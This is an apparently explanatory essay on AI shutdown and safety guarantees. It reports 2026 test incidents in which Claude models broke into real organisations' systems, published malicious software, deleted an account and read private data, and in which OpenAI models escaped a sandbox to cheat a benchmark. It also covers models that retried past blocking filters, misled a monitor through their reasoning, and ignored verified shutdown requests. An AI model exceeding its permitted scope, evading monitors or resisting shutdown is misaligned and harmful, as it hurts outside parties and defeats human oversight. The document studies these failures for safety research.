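In 2026, several AI companies found that their language models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the fullest account, an assessment of four incidents, in September. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, where a model has to break into a target machine and find a piece of secret text. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but not which systems belonged to the exercise. In fact, a configuration error had left the internet accessible.

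The models could give the same commands as in a sealed test, so a list of commands would have been complete. But some of those commands could now affect outsiders, which the designers had not accounted for.

| Model | How the designers' list differed from the real options | What the model took the outside systems to be |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It left out publishing software to the real public | Part of a simulation |
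| Claude Opus 4.7 | It left out attacking a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | It left out attacking outside systems, and included a target that shut down after 24 hours | Other contestants' targets, until it recognised a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It left out attacking outside systems, and included an "abort" command that didn't work | Part of the exercise |

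Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user records and deleted an account. The research model got into one outside system, and the early Opus 4.6 read one person's private information.

These four incidents involved seven runs. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Such incidents are therefore rare, but the search doesn't show how often a model will attack outsiders when it has the chance, because most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking exercises.

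Anthropic's July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), had called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The September assessment was harsher. It found that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that interfered with the task, and had recklessly continued when this could cause harm. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task.

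### Did the models know the targets were real?

If Mythos 5 sincerely believed that everything was a simulation, then it did not see harming a real company as one of its options, and the test would be mostly to blame. Anthropic investigated this by replaying the transcripts from chosen points, with small changes, to see what the model would do next.

Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its commands one at a time, judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only 1% as real. With evidence that the systems were real added just before it committed to its plan, the model said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. Telling it bluntly that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by its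 original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised the option of attacking a real company but was wrong about whether it was allowed. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. In replays, it went on interacting with the company's site about 69% of the time. A record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the figure to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was just reading. A firm message from the operator cut it to zero.

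The research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, and in July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign. In replays from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which makes the original stop look more like luck. If each further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would continue for about 180 actions on average. Anthropic notes that the chances may not be independent, in which case some runs might never stop.

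### A way to give up

The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, saw that the task was impossible, and tried to abort. The abort command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into a third party's machine. Its situation was like that of the can-collecting robot with its charging base unplugged. A proof that aborting was the model's best action would not have helped, because it could not actually abort.

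Anthropic also told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if it believed the environment had failed and could justify this. When Anthropic replayed the task from the point where the model found its target gone, the model quit within four turns every time. From a later point, after the model had deliberated about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. An extra option can therefore make an agent safer, but here it worked much better before the model had convinced itself to continue.

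Blocking actions had mixed results. A filter from one of Anthropic's coding products would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, which the filter also blocked. Arbital's account of nearest unblocked strategies predicts such attempts. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack once blocked. The same filter would have stopped only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because the filter was instructed to permit ordinary capture-the-flag work and the run looked like that.

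A separate monitor read both the models' reasoning and their actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because, after reading the reasoning, it also concluded that everything was simulated. When it read the actions without the reasoning, it flagged about half of them.

### Similar cases at other companies

Meta had a similar incident with its Muse Spark model. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) quotes Meta as blaming a configuration error by Irregular, an outside testing firm. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), Google's Gemini models broke into three companies' servers in May during a test run by the same firm, and reportedly took no information. In both cases, as in Anthropic's tests, the designers' list left out the option of reaching outside systems. Irregular was also Anthropic's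 partner in its four incidents, so these are not independent discoveries, but they do show that models from different developers will use such an option.

Fortune (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. According to Anthropic's July report, they got out through a previously unknown software flaw. The Claude models had used access that was left open, whereas OpenAI's models found an option that the designers didn't know existed. An incapacity guarantee for OpenAI's test environment would have failed even if someone had checked every setting.

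### How other Claude models behaved

Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since built simulations of such situations. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in a misconfigured exercise, tried to leave its sandbox (the closed environment it was meant to stay in) during ordinary coding work, or attacked a simulated Hugging Face.

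| Model | Severe harm in an exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

A model's rank depends heavily on the situation. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but caused severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises. The first column probably overstates the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had expressed the correct belief that at least part of the situation was fake.

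The last column shows that training affects how often a model attacks. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its rewards attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs.

Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place on mock websites, where a model is correct to conclude that "this is only a simulation." In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used that conclusion to excuse reckless or dishonest acts. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but suggests that such training may incline models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. A model learns little about real victims if its attacks in training never have any, much as training never corrects its score for a masked action.

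### These are not the agents in the theorems

The robot in the off-switch game has fixed values, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the best action on its list. The Claude models did not behave this way. Mythos 5 interpreted the same evidence differently depending on what it had already been doing. A reminder of the exercise's scope stopped it in 90% of replays when it came just before the next action, but in only 40% when the same information came three turns earlier. When the research model was replayed from a single point, it usually didn't stop but sometimes did, whereas an agent with one best option would do the same thing every time.

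The incidents can't refute any of the proofs, because the proofs are about a different kind of agent. They do support Neth's doubt that a realistic agent will always update its beliefs correctly. They also show that something as ordinary as a network setting can make a list of options wrong, and that an agent may use options the list left out for hours before anyone notices.

### Telling an agent to stop

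*Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, reports an experiment in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task (cited in Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, *ShutdownMod*, 2026). Tampering was a real and recognised option that a safety argument listing only "stop" and "carry on" would have missed.

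In shutdown tests, an agent that ignores an instruction to stop isn't necessarily resisting, because it often can't tell whether the instruction comes from its operator or from an attacker who slipped it into the text. Biyani and colleagues addressed this by letting the agent check a digital signature.

Their method takes the record of an agent's work, cuts it off partway, inserts a request to stop and notes what the model does next. The instructions list four responses: stop, postpone, refuse, or check the signature. They tested seven models on 50 records from each of three collections: software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and real developers' sessions with coding agents (SWE-chat). With six wordings of the request and ten sampled positions for each record, this came to 63,000 tests. The first four columns of figures show how often each model failed to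 comply. The last column shows how many of 32 fake requests, planted in files and other data, made the model stop.

| Model | Software bugs | Command line | Developer sessions | Command line, no signature check | Fake requests obeyed, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 |
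| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 |

With the signature check available, four of the seven models almost always complied, and those four never failed in the developer sessions. Those sessions were also the hardest to recognise as tests. Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. They gave the developer sessions an average score of 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of real use, and gave the other two collections about 0.95 and 0.98.

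When models failed to comply on the first two collections, they mostly didn't use the listed responses. Only 17% of the failures on software bugs and 29% of those on the command line were refusals or postponements. In most of the rest, the model issued the next command for its task, an option the instructions hadn't listed. Biyani and colleagues' scoring counted these cases as failures, but a monitor that looked only for "postpone" and "refuse" would have missed most of the failures.

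The comparison without a signature check suggests that ambiguity explains much of the noncompliance. Fable 5 failed to comply with 23% of the command-line requests that it couldn't verify and none of those that it could. The unverified version also dropped the named operator and the reminder about checking, so the signature may not account for the whole difference. DeepSeek did slightly better without any of the three. The planted requests show the opposite danger. Gemini, which rarely ignored a genuine request, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes. The designers' list of people who could halt the agent was too short in that version, because anyone who could put text in a file that the agent would read could also halt it.

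Ambiguity does not explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, 61% of them came after the model had checked the signature and the check had shown that the request was genuine. Some of the stated reasons were that the task came first or that it was nearly finished. Kimi cited a warning about its token budget, which told it to stop at once, as a reason to hurry and apply its fix. Other failures look more like confusion than resistance. In 18.5% of the failures in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose "postpone". A separate model sorted these stated reasons, which may not be the real causes.

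The tests measured a model's reply to a single request, and the researchers blocked any task commands in that reply. A reply of "stop" doesn't prove that a running agent would have stayed off. The tests also gave the models no chance to prevent the request from being sent. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. They suggest that future tests put the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where an agent could interfere with it.

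## Can a guarantee cover actions that nobody listed?

Biyani and colleagues could have added "carry on with the task" to the responses listed in their shutdown tests, but the tests would still not have covered other unlisted responses. Some guarantees avoid this problem by depending on something other than a list of actions, such as the states the system can reach, its effects, its preferences or its capabilities.

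### Where the system can go

Suppose engineers fit the can-collecting robot with a cut-off that disconnects its motors and arm when its charge falls to a small reserve. The reserve powers only a radio beacon, and somebody always carries the robot to its base before the beacon runs down. The battery now has four possible states. For each one, the engineers write down every state the robot could be in an hour later, whatever it does in the meantime:

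| Charge now | Where the listed actions can lead | Where the model lets the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| High | High, low | High, low, reserve |
| Low | High, low, reserve | High, low, reserve |
| Reserve | High, reserve | High, reserve |
| Flat | High, flat | High, flat |

In the model, a robot that starts with a high charge can only move among the high, low and reserve states, so its battery never goes flat.

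A model that allows every transition the real system can make, and perhaps some that it can't, is an over-approximation. If T is the set of real transitions and M is the set in the model, then

T ⊆ M implies (states reachable through T) ⊆ (states reachable through M).

Every path the real system can take is also a path in the model, so if no path in the model reaches an unsafe state, no real path does either.

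The last column of the table doesn't depend on a list of actions, so it covers some that nobody listed. Searching at double speed might take the robot from high to reserve within an hour, and charging from the fridge's socket takes it from low to high. The model already allows both transitions. (The food still spoils, because the model describes only the battery.)

A proof that an action is best does not carry over in the same way. At high charge, an hour's search is worth 3 points and waiting is worth 1. Suppose that ending up in reserve scores −3, because somebody has to fetch the robot. An ordinary search never drains a full battery that far, but the model includes that transition. An analyst who knows that waiting uses no charge, and who scores each action by its worst possible result in the model, would value searching at −3 and waiting at 1. The analyst could then validly prove that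 waiting is best in the model, although searching is best for the real robot. Property alpha doesn't help, because the extra transition has changed the value of searching.

### Shields

An engineer can write an action mask by hand, but a shield is computed from a model. The algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) turns a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment into a game in which the environment chooses what the agent observes next and the agent chooses an action. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state in such a game as one where the agent has a strategy that satisfies the safety requirement whatever the environment does. The shield blocks any action that could take the agent out of the safe states.

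In an example about the level in a tank, the 2017 shield blocks an action that might be harmless, since the level might stay the same for a step. It blocks the action because the model also allows a worse result, which the algorithm has to treat as possible.

This caution does not extend to events outside the model. The game for the tank has 602 states, including a "paradise state" that it enters whenever the environment does something the model rules out, and from which the agent always wins. This is a reasonable way to prove that the agent is safe if the environment follows the model, but the proof counts an unmodelled transition as a success. When Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) write in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that shielding "ensures provable safety", the proof therefore depends on a model of the environment.

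Newer shields make weaker assumptions about what actions do. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its shield works even if an adversary picks the transition probabilities from the range the model allows. But the proof starts from the fact that the simplified model has the same actions as the detailed one, A(s) = A_α(α(s)), where α(s) is the simplified version of state s. The shield therefore allows for uncertainty about what the listed actions do, but not about which actions exist.

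Other shields learn from data how the environment behaves. The theorem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) holds with a chosen probability, such as 99%, under three assumptions. Small changes in what the agent does must have proportionally small effects, the learned model's error margins must be accurate, and a mean and a variance must be enough to describe the uncertainty about where the agent will be. The paper reports that these assumptions generally held in its experiments. A hidden switch would violate the first assumption, because a tiny extra movement could have a large effect.

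The main difficulty with over-approximation is that a model broad enough to be true may leave the agent with nothing useful to do. A true over-approximation of Rob has to allow for clerks who book a room when he emails them, so a shield against unapproved bookings would have to block every email to a hotel. The battery example was easier because there are few ways to drain the battery once the cut-off is in place. But if the robot could use its gripper to bypass the cut-off, the battery could go from low to flat, and the proof would no longer apply.

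### Judging an agent by its effects

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, state safety requirements in terms of what an agent causes. In their model, the agent makes a decision, the human may ask it to shut down, and the agent makes a second decision. The agent can have any set of options at each decision. The system counts as shut down only if all its subagents have shut down too. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

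- **Obedience:** if the human asked for shutdown, the system would certainly shut down. This is written P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where S = 0 means shutdown, H = 0 means a request, and "do" means supposing that the request is made, whatever the human would otherwise have done.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever she would expect, given what she can observe, to be better off with the agent shut down.
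- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not leave her below a neutral level of zero, on average.

Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent has a non-negative expected value for the human. In any situation she can distinguish, either letting the agent continue is at least as good for her as shutdown, or she asks for shutdown and the agent shuts down. On average, she therefore does at least as well as she would with the agent shut down. Because the agent is cautious, the expected value of shutdown is at least zero.

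Caution prevents an agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose Alice gets −5 if the agent carries on and 0 if it shuts down. She asks it to shut down, and it does. But if the agent first changes the value of shutdown to −10, she is right not to ask. She is then vigilant and the agent is obedient, but she gets −5 instead of 0.

Nobody has to list harmful actions to apply these conditions. The helper that ignores the shutdown button violates obedience, because it is a subagent that keeps running. The chatbot in Carey and Everitt's example also violates obedience, because it opens a new chat window after the user tells it to stop.

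They also prove that obedience and vigilance protect people whose values change. A policy has both properties exactly when, after any change in the human's values and behaviour that doesn't make her less vigilant, she would do at least as well as with shutdown. Another chatbot in the paper manipulates and disobeys the user, but works out what she values and shuts down when it should. That works until what she values is being obeyed. Her expected utility then falls to −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

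The conditions still allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue because the overall result is good.

The same causal approach helps with the problem of the arm that presses the agent's button if a coin lands tails, which Soares and his co-authors left open. Causal indifference, a method that Carey and Everitt analyse, is instead based on what would happen if something outside the agent's control set the button to "unpressed". The coin would still be equally likely to land either way, so normal work would be worth 5 with or without the arm. This method also gives the agent a reason to avoid building helpers that ignore the button, but not a reason to keep the human properly informed.

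Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that picks the most rewarding policy among those that satisfy all three conditions. To use it directly, a designer would need the human's true utility function and an accurate model of what every policy would do. They acknowledge that a designer with that utility function could simply build an agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as penalising irreversible effects, but vigilance must hold with probability one, and they expect some existing methods to fall short.

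"Shutdown" also needs a definition. Abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has passed its work to others might achieve nothing. If Rob has already emailed the clerk, a designer has to decide whether the clerk counts as a subagent.

### Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

Elliott Thornley tries to remove the motive for resisting shutdown. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, more patient agents will give up more now to influence whether anyone presses their shutdown button later. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. Thornley says that an agent prefers one option to another if it always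 chooses that option when offered both, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Thornley proves that such an agent, if it also meets some conditions he expects competent agents to meet, will be "neutral". It will never pay a cost to make some trajectory lengths more likely than others. His example is a badly aligned agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
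|---|---|---|
| Chance of running for one step | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of running for two steps | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because that gives one more paperclip at each length.

The proof applies to situations in which, for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is better at some length and no worse at any. This includes ways of resisting that nobody has thought of. Thornley defends the condition with a general argument that resisting uses up some time, energy or computing power, which the agent could almost always have spent on its goal. Even a tiny loss is enough. Adding options can't make the agent choose a way of resisting that it has already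 rejected in favour of an available way of allowing shutdown. A longer list of actions is therefore much less of a problem for this proof than for the off-switch theorem.

The guarantee does not cover cases where the agent can resist shutdown without giving anything up. The paperclip agent might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. Thornley points out that this would be an accident, and suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

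The helper that ignores the button is harder to deal with. If building it raises the agent's score from 10 to 11 at every trajectory length, neutrality requires the agent to build it. Thornley replies that the easiest way for an agent to make new agents is to copy itself, and the copies would also be neutral. Making capable agents that weren't neutral would probably take a training process, which people could watch for. This is a good reply about capable agents, but it doesn't cover an ordinary program that keeps a machine running, since such a program has no preferences and needs no training.

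Thornley also considers an agent that would take successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose it now expects 10 paperclips instead of 2 if it resists and runs for two steps. Resisting is then better at that length but allowing shutdown is better at the other, so neutrality doesn't settle the choice.

Thornley adds a stronger rule to make agents useful. The agent adds up its expected utility at each length and ignores how likely each length is. This lets it invest, because earning nothing now and $3 later scores 0 + 3 = 3, while earning $1 now and nothing later scores 1 + 1 = 2. But if each paperclip counts as one unit of utility, the same rule makes the agent resist shutdown in the previous case, since resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4.

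One of Thornley's replies is that the agent would put very little effort into resisting, because surviving after little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, this effort raises the agent's chance of a second step only from 10% to 10.01%. But how much a little effort achieves depends on what the agent can do. If one short command could copy it to another computer, a little effort would be enough.

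### A requirement for stated circumstances

Thorstad argues that this kind of training imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. He discusses experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a grid. In one example with two coins, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button and collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time, and would do so no matter how many coins the longer game offered.

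Thornley expects capable agents to face a different kind of choice, in which they think any trajectory length is possible whatever they do. They would therefore not choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown, but they would still give up nothing to run for longer. For example, if a flat battery counted as shutdown, a neutral can-collecting robot would not give up a single point to avoid running flat.

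Thorstad prefers a narrower requirement. In a stated set of circumstances, C, the agent should shut down when asked and should not try to prevent such requests. Outside C, it should pursue its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, C contains only situations in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, so a coding agent that finishes its task before stopping would not violate the requirement.

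He also points out that nobody has asked the agent in Thornley's three-action theorem to shut down. A request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. Suppose an agent values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. If a request leads it to believe there is a 1% chance that carrying on would lose it 1,000 points, carrying on is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so it would want to shut down.

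This works only if the agent cares enough about the catastrophe and believes the warning. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects agents to fail in these ways needs to argue for it. That is fair to ask of someone who predicts a catastrophe, but anyone who offers a safety guarantee has to show that the agent won't fail.

A requirement that applies only in stated circumstances also depends on somebody recognising those circumstances. An unlisted action can make a harmless situation dangerous without anyone noticing. Claude Mythos 5 mistook real computer systems for a simulation, and an agent that made the same mistake about a real catastrophe would not know that the requirement applied to it.

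### Searching for missing actions

Designers could also let an agent look for the missing actions, using the "explore" action of Halpern and colleagues. Let D(1, t) be the chance of finding the last undiscovered action on attempt t, if all earlier attempts have failed. Provided that no single attempt is certain to succeed, the agent can learn to play nearly optimally exactly when

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … = ∞.

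The chance of still having missed the action after many attempts is the product of the chances of failing each time. That product shrinks to zero if the sum is infinite, but not if it is finite:

| Chance of discovery on attempt t | Still missed after 10 attempts | Still missed after 1,000 | Missed forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50.05% | 50% |

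The last row is an example from the paper. The agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it is worth, but has only a 50% chance of ever finding it.

How D changes over time depends on the search. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it as they rule out places, while someone looking for a mathematical proof may become less hopeful with each failure. Random tests of a fixed set of possible actions each have the same chance of success.

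The paper's algorithm stops exploring a state once the values of D add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of overall failure. For one state, a δ of 5% and a constant 1% chance of discovery per attempt, that takes 439 attempts. If there was anything to find, the chance of having missed it is then about 1.2%.

A designer could use the same calculation to decide how long to test a system, but would first need to know D, which the algorithm takes as given. If the true chance of discovery were 0.1% per attempt instead of 1%, there would be a 64% chance that 439 attempts had missed the action. Even with an infinite sum, the search can take too long to be practical. For example, picking 20-token messages at random has a constant chance of finding any particular one, so the sum is infinite, but there are far too many messages to try.

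A more basic objection to using the theorem as a safety guarantee is that it concerns earning rewards. Reverse Bayesianism constrains what the agent should believe after discovering a new action, but the agent still has to learn what the action does, which the algorithm does by trying it repeatedly. If the can-collecting robot had no cut-off and discovered double-speed searching, it would probably flatten its battery several times while learning about it. Designers can accept that in a test that is really closed.

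### Listing capabilities instead of actions

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing ordinary work. The designers would make shutdown hard enough to achieve that a weak system would do its work instead. A system close to being dangerous could achieve it, and would shut itself down. Soares and his co-authors wanted an agent to have no incentive to get its shutdown button pressed, whereas this proposal relies on such an incentive.

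Conitzer describes a system by its level of each capability and sketches a proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous one. The proof assumes that, for every dangerous combination of capabilities:

- some lower combination is enough to reach the shutdown mechanism
- developers will test a system between the two before building anything stronger
- that system will shut itself down immediately
- the developers will then stop building stronger systems.

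Suppose that persuasion is the only dangerous capability, that it becomes dangerous at level 8, and that a system can reach the shutdown mechanism at level 6 or above. The developers test a system at level 7, it shuts itself down, and they stop there.

Because the first assumption contains the word "every", the designers would, as Conitzer says, have to anticipate all dangerous capabilities. A list of capabilities should be much shorter than a list of actions, since one capability, such as unrestricted access to the web, covers a huge number of actions. But if the designers overlooked a capability, a system could become dangerous through it without being able to reach the shutdown mechanism. With luck, the system would first develop another capability that was on the list. Conitzer offers this as a reason to use the method alongside other safety measures rather than alone.

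The second assumption rules out sudden jumps in capability. But a system can gain access to the web without any change to the model if a network that should have been closed is open, as in Anthropic's tests. That is a sudden jump if access counts as a capability, as it does in Conitzer's examples.

Conitzer also questions the other two assumptions. A system might start other AI systems before shutting itself down, to make sure the shutdown succeeds. Its developers might respond to each shutdown by making the next one harder to reach. He thinks something would probably go wrong eventually, for example because an unanticipated dangerous capability emerged.

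### Where the burden goes

The approaches differ most clearly when they face the same unlisted action. Suppose an agent discovers that it can copy itself to another computer:

| Approach | What has to be right instead of the action list | What happens with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation and shields | The model allows every real transition | The shield can block it if the model includes the other computer |
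| Carey and Everitt's conditions | The definition of shutdown and the predicted effects of each policy | It violates obedience if it counts as a subagent and would keep running |
| Thornley's preferences | The agent's training, and the claim that resisting always has a cost | The agent won't make it just to avoid shutdown if that costs anything, but may make it to get more work done |
| Thorstad's requirement | The description of the circumstances, and the agent's ability to recognise them | It matters only if it prevents a shutdown or a request in those circumstances |
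| Exploring for unknown actions | The estimated chance of discovery | Testers may find it first, but still have to decide whether it is safe |
| Conitzer's safety valve | The list of dangerous capabilities, and gradual progress | The system shuts itself down before it can make one, if copying is on the list |

Engineers can most easily check that a shield's requirements are met when a physical limit, like the robot's cut-off, restricts everything the system can do. A language model with access to email and the web has few such limits. Carey and Everitt's conditions and the preferences Thornley proposes suit it better, because they don't require knowing everything its actions could lead to. But someone still has to show that a particular trained model meets those conditions or has those preferences, and Nayebi's undecidability result rules out a test that gives the right answer for every agent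 and environment.
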